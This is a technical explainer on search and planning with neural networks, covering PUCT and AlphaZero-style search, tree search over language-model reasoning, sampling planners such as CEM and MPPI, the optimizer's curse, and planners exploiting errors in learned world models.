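A policy network is a neural network that learns to give each available action in a state a probability of being a good choice. A value network learns to estimate a state's value, which in Go is the chance of winning. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who recently rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, explains how both networks shrink the search tree in *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode from May 2026. The policy network makes the tree narrower because the search can skip bad moves. The value network makes it shallower because simulations no longer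 have to reach the end of the game.

### How PUCT uses the network's suggestions

AlphaGo and its successors choose actions inside the tree with PUCT, a relative of UCB1. At each node the search takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The average $Q$, the visit counts $N$ and the exploration constant $c$ have the same roles as in UCT. The new term, $P(s,a)$, is the action's prior, which is the probability the policy network gives it before any search. According to the study cards for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, the policy network supplies only this term, and the search keeps the others in the tree. The bonus is largest for actions with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to an action adds 1 to the denominator, while the numerator grows only with the square root of all visits to the node, so the average soon matters more than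 the prior.

Suppose the courier robot has a policy network that learned from drivers who usually take the main road. It gives the main road a prior of 0.7, the bridge 0.2 and the hills 0.1. Suppose also that the value network puts the bridge at 0.85 and the main road at 0.6, that $c = 1$, and that untried routes count as 0. The first 15 simulations all take the main road. The 16th tries the bridge, and the next nine follow it:

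| Route | Prior | Visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.7 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Bridge | 0.2 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Hills | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search now favors a different route from the one drivers usually take, and it hasn't run any simulations of the hills. UCB1 would have tried the hills within the first three simulations.

A low prior can also keep the search from trying a good action soon enough. If the network had given the bridge a prior of 0.01, the search would first have tried it after about 3,800 simulations. With a prior of 0.001, it would have taken about 360,000. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, Lee won the fourth game, helped by an unexpected 78th move. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the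 chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. The low prior may not fully explain why the search overlooked Lee's move, because AlphaGo gave the same odds to its own most famous move, the 37th of the second game, and its search still chose it.

### A value estimate in place of a random simulation

When UCT adds a new node, it takes random actions until the end and backs up the result. With a value network, the search instead evaluates the new state once and backs up the network's estimate. This can immediately correct the courier's mistake about the bridge. A random turn at the junction is worth 0.5 on average, but a network that learned from robots that turn left should give the junction a value near 0.9.

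The estimate is also less noisy. One simulated game from an even position gives only a win or a loss, so the search must average 25 games to bring the standard error down to 0.1. A network with a typical error of 0.1 is as accurate after one evaluation. However, as with Tesauro and Galperin's shortened rollouts, repeating the evaluation doesn't remove the network's bias. The search can correct that bias only by looking further ahead, to positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

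### Training the policy to imitate the search

A search usually chooses better than the policy network that guides it, so its results can serve as training data. Suppose a search at the depot ends with 890 visits to the bridge, 80 to the main road and 30 to the hills. Dividing by the total gives target probabilities $\pi$ of 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03, and training moves the network's own probabilities $p$ towards them. The program also records the final result $z$ and trains the value estimate $v$ to predict it. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, minimises

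$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

With the old priors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the second part of the loss is 1.53. It falls to its minimum of 0.41 when the network matches the search. The next search then starts from better priors and produces better targets.

Jang learned how much these targets matter when he first trained his network on the moves of whichever side had won. Its win rate against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, rose to about 50% and stopped there. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained the problem with an example of two evenly matched players who each make 150 moves per game. Suppose one of them wins 51 games out of 100 because of a single exceptional move. Copying that player's moves from its wins gives 7,650 training examples, only one of which teaches the network anything new. Imitating a search gives the network a separate correction for every move, even in a lost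 game.

The search is not guaranteed to be better than the network, though Jang calls it a heuristic that works in practice. It can recommend a worse move than the policy would have if it runs too few simulations, or if the value network misjudges the positions at the edge of the tree and the errors spread up to the root.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Silver, Huang and colleagues described the first AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). Its policy network trained on about 30 million positions from human games and learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself, and those games supplied the training data for the value network. At each new node, the search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. AlphaGo played better with this average than with either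 one alone. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used neither the human games nor the simulated ones. It began with random play, used one network for both priors and values, and learned only from its own searches of 1,600 simulations per move. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Jang also left out the simulated games, which made his program much faster.

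Silver and his colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero both with search and without it:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, policy network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the 2017 network was slightly weaker than the complete 2015 program. Adding search raised its Elo rating by 2,130 points. A 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss, so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though Elo ratings are unreliable for gaps that large.

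AlphaZero (2018) dropped most of AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific features, such as the extra training positions made by rotating and reflecting the board, and the same program learned chess and shogi as well. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. UCT had played chess worse than a shallow minimax search, but AlphaZero largely overcame that weakness with learned priors and values. This doesn't establish that tree search by simulation is the better method for chess, since Stockfish later returned to the top of computer chess after adding a small neural network to its minimax-style search.

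MuZero (2019) no longer needed the rules to search. It converts the current position into an internal state and learns to predict how each action changes that state, then uses this learned model to build the whole search tree. It still receives the legal moves at the root. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games. DeepMind reported that increasing its search time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points, but that extra search helped much less in the Atari games.

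Training and search can partly replace each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that for each tenfold increase in training compute, a program playing Hex needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong.

These programs have also become cheap to build. Jang had about \$10,000 in donated computing and spent about \$3,000 of it on his final training run. But he trained his program against KataGo, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had a strong opponent from the start. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether his program could learn from scratch.

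### Where the search does its work

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show the benefit of searching during play, but the network also learned everything from earlier searches. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2021) separated these effects in MuZero by switching search on or off for choosing actions during training, for producing the policy's training targets, and for choosing actions in the final test. The tasks included Ms. Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and several simulated robots.

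Hamrick and colleagues found that search helped most during training, both by improving the targets the agent learned from and by leading it to more useful experience. Adding search in the final test usually made a small difference. Shallow trees with simple simulations did as well as more complicated searches, except in the tasks that needed the hardest reasoning. Full-size Go is probably one of these, since a single tactical mistake can lose the game. They also found that search was not enough to make an agent perform well in situations unlike its training.

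When a search is run mainly to produce training data, designers have a reason to keep it small, but PUCT can fail in small searches. Suppose that in heavy traffic the main road and the hills are each worth 0.3 and the bridge is worth 0.9, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. A courier that samples its route from the network has an expected value of 0.42. A PUCT search with two simulations and accurate values never reaches the bridge, so it recommends the main road, which is worth only 0.3. Training the network to imitate that search would make the courier worse. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which sometimes leads the search to try a neglected action but doesn't reliably fix the problem.

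Danihelka, Guez and colleagues proposed a repair in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022). For each action $a$ the search draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g(a) = -\ln(-\ln u), \qquad f(a) = g(a) + \ln p(a)$$

Because the numbers $g(a)$ follow the Gumbel distribution, the action with the highest $f$ is an exact random sample from the policy $p$, and the top two or top ten are a sample without repeats. The search examines only these top actions and divides its simulations among them by Sequential Halving. It then picks the one with the highest $f(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $q(a)$ is the action's estimated value and $\sigma$ is an increasing function.

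If the values are accurate, this choice is on average at least as good as the policy's own. Let $A$ be the action with the highest $f$ and $B$ the action that the search picks. Then $f(A) \ge f(B)$ and $f(B)+\sigma(q(B)) \ge f(A)+\sigma(q(A))$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\sigma(q(B)) \ge \sigma(q(A))$, so $B$ is worth at least as much as $A$, which is a sample from the policy. In the courier example, two sampled routes include the bridge 49% of the time, which raises the expected value from 0.42 to 0.59.

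Gumbel MuZero, the version of MuZero that uses this method, learned 9-by-9 Go even with two simulations per move. With many simulations per move, it performed about as well as the original MuZero.

### Searching over a language model's reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A tree search can treat this as a planning problem in which each node is the question plus the text written so far, and each action adds more text. The world model is trivial because the next state is always the old text plus the new text. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes this as deterministic planning. The text can still be wrong about whatever it describes, so the hard part is proposing good steps and scoring them.

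If each action is a single token, the tree is far too wide. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{15}$ possible continuations after three tokens, while Go has about 47 million possible openings of three moves. Most systems therefore use longer steps, such as a line of a solution or a fixed amount of text. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during training, adds 256 tokens at each node. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its longest solutions have about 64 steps. The paper also tested steps of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and found that longer steps gave the tree fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. In other systems, each node is a complete answer, and an action rewrites it.

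The program can't list every possible line of text, so it samples a few from the language model and searches among those. If 5% of the model's suggestions at a node are correct, four samples will include a correct one 19% of the time, and 24 samples will 71% of the time. When all the samples are wrong, searching further below that node won't help.

A tree search can score final answers or unfinished solutions. Some systems run the program the model wrote, some take a vote among several answers, and some use the language model to grade its own work. Scoring unfinished solutions guides the search earlier, but it requires estimating how promising an argument is before anyone knows whether it works.

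Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the result, as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with tests. They report that studies in these areas often find gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always picking the most likely next token. That comparison favours search, because greedy decoding uses far less computation. A fairer test would let both methods generate the same number of tokens.

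The more candidates a search produces, the more reliable its checker must be. Suppose a search produces one correct solution and 100 wrong ones. A perfect checker accepts only the correct one, but a scorer that also accepts 5% of the wrong ones leaves about five wrong solutions alongside it. A search guided by such a scorer can do even worse, because it favours candidates that the scorer overrates.

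### ReSCALE and the cost of searching more

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bigger budget improves this kind of search. They used Llama2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, and two sets of problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. In Game24, the task is to write an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers.

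ReSCALE is a tree search method for language models. The model was first trained on worked solutions. A value network was then trained on 51 sampled solutions per problem to estimate, from an unfinished solution, how likely the final answer was to be right. Each action in the tree was one line. The baseline was an AlphaZero-style search with PUCT. ReSCALE instead uses Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving at the root. Deeper in the tree, it combines the model's probabilities with the value estimates and spreads visits in proportion to the result.

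ReSCALE weights the values heavily, using the function $\sigma(v) = (50 + N_{\max})\,v$, where $N_{\max}$ is the visit count of the most-visited action. Even before the first visit, a lead of 0.1 in value outweighs a 148-fold difference in probability.

The table gives mean accuracy over several settings of tree width, tree depth and number of simulations. Best-of-32 generates 32 complete solutions and keeps the one the value network scores highest.

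| Method | Budget | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K | Game24 tokens | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| ReSCALE | Small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
| AlphaZero-style | Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| ReSCALE | Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| AlphaZero-style | Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
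| ReSCALE | Large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |
| Best-of-32 | – | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% as its budget grew from medium to large, while ReSCALE's rose to 58.4%. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that had led to wrong answers and found that PUCT kept returning to a few actions, and that larger budgets made this imbalance worse. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Replacing its Sequential Halving with PUCT lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing its Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7, so most of the improvement came from dividing the simulations more evenly.

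Ugadiarov and colleagues compare the decline to lookahead pathology, but the causes seem to differ. The search explored too little here, whereas more exploration made the pathology worse in Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial games.

The large searches generated about five times as many tokens as best-of-32 on GSM8K, so their results aren't directly comparable. Nobody tested a best-of-N method with 16,000 tokens. The small searches are more informative because they used fewer tokens than best-of-32 and still beat it on both tasks, so the tree made better use of the model's output.

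The case for larger budgets is weaker than the averages suggest. ReSCALE gained 3.3 points on GSM8K but used at least eight times as many tokens. With the best settings for each budget, it scored 60.2% with the medium budget and 59.7% with the large one. On Game24, the AlphaZero-style search achieved the highest score, 86.7%, with a small budget. ReSCALE seems to protect against badly chosen settings more than it raises the best achievable accuracy.

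Llama2-7B is also small and old. By early 2025, an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could solve 83.9% of MATH-500, a set of much harder problems, in single attempts. It was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The decline under PUCT may not appear in a model that proposes better steps and evaluates them more accurately.

Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two other searches on newer but still small Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The searches had different problems with their token budgets. One, a Monte Carlo tree search called DPTS, often ran out of tokens before it finished a single solution. With the smaller model and 3,000 tokens, it produced an answer to only 29% of the MATH-500 problems. With 10,000 tokens, it answered 71%, and its accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5%.

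The other method, SSDP, merges branches whose text looks similar and permanently discards the continuations of one of them. It answered 69% of the same problems with a limit of 3,000 tokens. It ran out of branches to extend, so it generated about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. Merging identical states saves work without losing anything, as in the courier's junction, but two similar lines of algebra can differ in a sign that changes the answer.

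### Why tree search did not scale for DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to repeat AlphaZero's training loop with a language model and gave up. The company had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, used a value network to guide a search over those steps, and trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found.

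The first difficulty for Guo and colleagues was the size of the search space. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but then the model could get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The second was the value network, which guides every step of the search. AlphaGo improved because its value network kept improving, and they could not reproduce that for text. They also tried scorers that grade individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct. They write that using a learned scorer of this kind inevitably leads the model to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

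A bad value estimate in a single search spoils one answer. It does more damage if the program also trains on the result, because the mistake then enters the network that will guide the next search.

DeepSeek-R1 instead learned from complete solutions whose final answers a program could check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version trained only this way, solved 77.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, in single attempts. Reaching that level didn't require tree search. Guo and colleagues say their failure with tree search doesn't prove it can't work, and they accept that it can improve a finished model's answers when paired with a good value network.

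Jang gives a similar explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Go has a fixed list of moves and a final score that gives a definite result to learn values from, but text has neither. He also objects to PUCT itself, because it depends on visit counts and a language model will probably never write the same thought twice, so the counts provide very little information. PUCT might also steer the search toward obvious, correct remarks that don't help solve the problem.

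Sampling a few steps and searching only among those, as ReSCALE does, restores useful counts, but the search then depends on the samples including a good step. Jang doesn't rule out a return of tree search in some other form. He thinks mathematics may suit it better than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and see which paths look promising.

### Where proofs can be checked

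AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gives the best evidence for that view. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program verify every step. Each node in the search tree is a state of the proof, with the statements still to be proved, and each action is a proof instruction in Lean. Some instructions split the goal into several parts, all of which the search must prove. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe the system in *Olympiad-level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

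At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days of computing, far longer than contestants get.

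Unlike DeepSeek's attempt, AlphaProof uses Lean, which limits the useful actions at each node and rejects every false proof. The system can therefore train on the proofs it finds without learning from wrong ones. AlphaProof can still prove the wrong theorem if someone mistranslates the problem. It also kept training on variations of the hardest problems while it tried to solve them, so its result doesn't show how much the tree search contributed on its own.

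Tests are a weaker checker for computer code. They can run automatically, but a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A search that generates thousands of programs is more likely to find one that passes by accident.

### What the leading systems are known to use

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, are publicly known to use neural networks with PUCT-style tree search. The companies behind the leading general-purpose language models publish much less about their methods. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said the model had learned by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. o1 scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem. Generating 1,000 answers and ranking them with a learned scorer raised this to 93%, but that method chooses among finished answers and doesn't build a search tree. Google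 said in 2025 that its Deep Think system explores several solutions in parallel and combines them.

Neither description mentions or rules out an AlphaZero-style tree search, in training or in use. Both predate the leading models of late 2026, and no public account establishes that any of those models plans its answers with a tree search. A long chain of thought can do some of what a tree search does, since the model can try an approach, detect a mistake and return to an earlier point. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 writes more for hard problems than for easy ones, whereas a typical tree search uses a fixed budget.

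### Networks that look ahead without a search program

Some networks appear to consider future moves even when no search program is running. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network on positions with one clearly best line of play. They could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity. Disturbing the activity linked to that future move changed the network's choice of current move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found representations of planned box movements inside a Sokoban agent and could redirect the agent by altering them. These results are good evidence that the networks use information about future actions, but they don't show that either network contains an explicit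 goal function, which designers could read or replace without retraining the rest of the agent. The experiments located future moves but didn't locate a separate part of the network that scores where those moves lead. Training a network to win, or to imitate a search, could teach it to recognise promising sequences directly, with its preferences spread across the same weights as its knowledge of the game.

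## Planning with an imperfect world model

A Go program has a fixed list of legal moves and can simulate the rules exactly. A robot usually has neither advantage. Its steering angle can be anything between hard left and hard right, so UCT can't try every action once. The robot also often has to learn its world model from recordings, which leaves errors in the model.

### Sampling whole plans

With continuous actions, planners often skip the tree and sample whole sequences of actions instead. The simplest method is random shooting:

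1. Draw $N$ random action sequences, each $H$ steps long.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and score the predicted outcome.
3. Keep the sequence with the highest score.

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) uses a closely related method to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Its planner compares 256 plans of 12 actions each, nearly all of them random variations on a plan that a policy network suggests.

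Random shooting needs many samples when a plan has many steps. If each of five steering angles must fall within the right tenth of its range, only one random plan in 100,000 is good. With ten angles, it's one in 10 billion.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses the results of each batch to choose the next one:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each action in the plan.
2. Sample a batch of plans from these distributions and score them with the world model.
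3. Keep the best few, called the elites.
4. Set each distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the elites.
5. Repeat from step 2, then return the final mean as the plan.

A typical search runs 30 iterations, each sampling 300 plans and keeping the best 30 as elites. The search narrows quickly and can converge too early. If the score rises steadily in one direction, each iteration moves the mean by about 1.75 standard deviations but shrinks the standard deviation to 41% of its previous size. The mean can therefore move only about three of the original standard deviations in total, however many iterations run.

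Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps every plan and takes a weighted average. If plan $a_i$ has score $S_i$, the new plan is

$$\bar a = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more weight the average gives to plans with higher scores. For three plans with scores of 10, 9 and 5, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 10$ they are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the best plan gets nearly all the weight. Like CEM, MPPI usually repeats the process with new samples around the result.

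Averaging can go wrong when two good plans differ. If the courier can pass a parked lorry on the left or on the right, the average of the two plans is to drive into it. The planner may not detect this, because CEM never scores the mean it returns.

### Replanning after each action

Robots that plan this way usually replan after every action or every few actions, as the courier does. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning can make up for a surprisingly bad model. Suppose the courier's van travels twice as far as its model predicts, and it plans to move forward 10 metres in five equal stages. If it carries out the whole plan, it ends up 10 metres too far. Its plan to come back then returns it to where it started, and it never arrives. If it replans after each stage, the first stage moves it 4 metres instead of 2, leaving 6. It divides those 6 metres into five new stages, the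 first of which leaves 3.6, and the van continues to close in on the target.

Replanning requires a new search each time and can't undo an action such as driving into deep water. To save work, many planners start each search from the rest of the previous plan, but this can keep them close to a bad plan. In Pandya's experiments, the block covered an average of 51.1% of the target when searches started from the previous plan and 78.4% when they started from the policy network's suggestion. The difference remained when an exact simulator replaced the learned model, with averages of 49.4% and 89.9% respectively.

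### The optimizer's curse

When a planner picks the option with the highest of many imperfect estimates, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave a simple example in which three options are each truly worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate.

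Let $\varphi$ be the density of that distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a draw is below $x$. All three estimates are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^3$, so the highest one has density $3\Phi(x)^2\varphi(x)$. Its expected value is

$$\int x\cdot 3\Phi(x)^2\varphi(x)\,dx = 6\int \Phi(x)\,\varphi(x)^2\,dx$$

This step integrates by parts, using $x\varphi(x) = -\varphi'(x)$. Since $\varphi^2$ is symmetric around 0 and $\Phi(x)+\Phi(-x)=1$, the integral on the right is half of $\int\varphi^2$, which itself equals $1/(2\sqrt\pi)$. The result is $3/(2\sqrt\pi)$, or about 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 but gets 0.

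The disappointment grows with the number of options, from 1.03 for four to 1.54 for ten and about 3.2 for 1,000. A wider search therefore raises expectations even when none of the added options is better.

The effect doesn't depend on normal errors or equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat v$ be an estimate and $v$ the true value, and let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $\hat v_c \ge \hat v_b$, and it can't be truly better than the best, so $v_c \le v_b$. Therefore

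$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages 0, so the left-hand side averages 0 or more.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, those figures are 0.21 and 92%. (A faulty simulation had led them to print 0.22 and 0.05 for the disappointment in 2006.)

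The bias toward overestimated options is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. For example, a traffic model that underestimates every route's travel time by ten minutes won't change which route the courier takes.

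Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. If true values have a normal prior with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the estimate's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected true value given the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat v] = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

Suppose routes in the courier's city have an average on-time rate of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot estimates 0.65 for a familiar road, with an error of about 0.02, and 0.75 for a new shortcut, with an error of about 0.2. The corrected values are 0.648 and 0.63, so the familiar road is the better choice.

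Choosing by corrected values removes the bias because each corrected value is already the average true value given everything the robot has seen, so seeing which is highest adds no information. But this holds only if the prior is right. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the correction is sensitive to the prior, perhaps especially when people have selected which results to correct. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to choose well or to know what the chosen option is worth. If every plan has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction lowers the planner's expectations but leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

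This remedy is hard to use with a learned world model. The model's errors are usually largest for unusual plans, nobody knows in advance how large they are, and running more simulations doesn't reduce them.

### When longer search makes the plan worse

Someone who keeps adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks can eventually get an image classifier to label it a tabby cat with 99% confidence. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) asks whether planners exploit errors in their world models in the same way. It tests three published models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which turn camera images into lists of features and predict how actions will change those features. The goal is a picture, and a plan's score is the distance between its predicted final features and the picture's features, so lower is better.

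In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. Tian and colleagues ran CEM for 30 iterations on 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in a simulator from the starting position. The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30. With 60 iterations, it fell to 0.28. The predicted cost fell throughout.

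This test gives a simple measure, which Tian and colleagues call the adversarial rate. Among the problems that the planner solves at some iteration, it is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point and lost 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved:

| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems lost by the end |
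|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |

The other six lost between 0% and 8%. So the problem is common but far from universal, and its size depends on the model and the task.

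The model's own predictions weren't a reliable way to identify bad plans. Tian and colleagues paired failed plans with successful ones and measured how often each score rated the failed plan as more suspicious, which guessing would get right half the time. The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Distance from the training data did slightly worse than guessing, because the failed plans had realistic predicted endings. The best score was right 63% of the time.

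The failures on Wall were traced to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted half the movement that an action really causes. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The most dramatic result therefore came from a fixable fault, though the developers had little reason to look for one because the model's error on held-out data had looked normal. The fault doesn't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher.

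Tian and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the world model alone. Each of its steps covers a block of five actions. They trained a small network $g$ on recorded data to look at the features before and after a block and work out the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then applies $g$ to its own predicted features and compares the answer with the actions it planned:

$$r(a) = \frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|\,g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\,\big\|^2$$

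Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted list of features at step $t$, and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions planned in that block. The planner adds a multiple of $r$ to the predicted cost. This penalizes plans that call for large movements but whose predicted features look like the result of small ones.

The sum matters because many different blocks of actions lead to the same place. An agent that moves left and then right ends up in the same place as one that moves right and then left. On a similar two-room task, a network could recover the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average.

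This round-trip check raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered the adversarial rate to 10%. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and from 0.56 to 0.94 for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It gave no significant gain where the adversarial rate was already low, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T, a task with a T-shaped block, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Designers should therefore run the test before adding the check. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems, and the test also requires a way to try several plans from the same starting point.

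### Why wider search helped in another study

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that more search made similar planners better. They compared a small CEM search, with 5 iterations of 64 plans, to the standard one with 30 iterations of 300. They also compared carrying out one plan to the end with replanning after every five simulator steps. These are the success rates for JEPA-WM:

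| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Standard search, one plan | Standard search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

But predicted cost was a poor way to choose the final plan. On PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, the last batch of the small search contained a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, yet the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in only 56.2%. After the standard search, the lowest-cost plan succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a random plan from the same batch succeeded in 76.9%.

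The two papers measured different parts of the same process. Zhang and Li tested only two search budgets, so their results could not reveal a peak in success rate between them. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that success peaked at 11 iterations, and 30 iterations could easily be better than 5 but worse than 11. The smaller search also did worse because it used far fewer plans per iteration.

The choice of tasks also matters, because Tian and colleagues found adversarial rates of only 0% to 8% on PointMaze and Push-T, two of Zhang and Li's three tasks in this comparison. On Wall, Zhang and Li used a different trained version of DINO-WM, which succeeded 64.6% of the time with one plan from the standard search. For JEPA-WM on Wall, Tian and colleagues report a final success rate of 71% with CEM, close to Zhang and Li's 73.6%. Even so, the search in Tian and colleagues' test had lost 14%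 of the problems it had solved.

Replanning can hide the remaining losses. Tian and colleagues' DINO-WM planner solved 88% of Wall problems when it could make a second plan, although the standard procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans get worse. The most direct way to find out whether Zhang and Li's success rates also peak early would be to execute their plans after every iteration.

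### Good enough to compare, too poor to optimise

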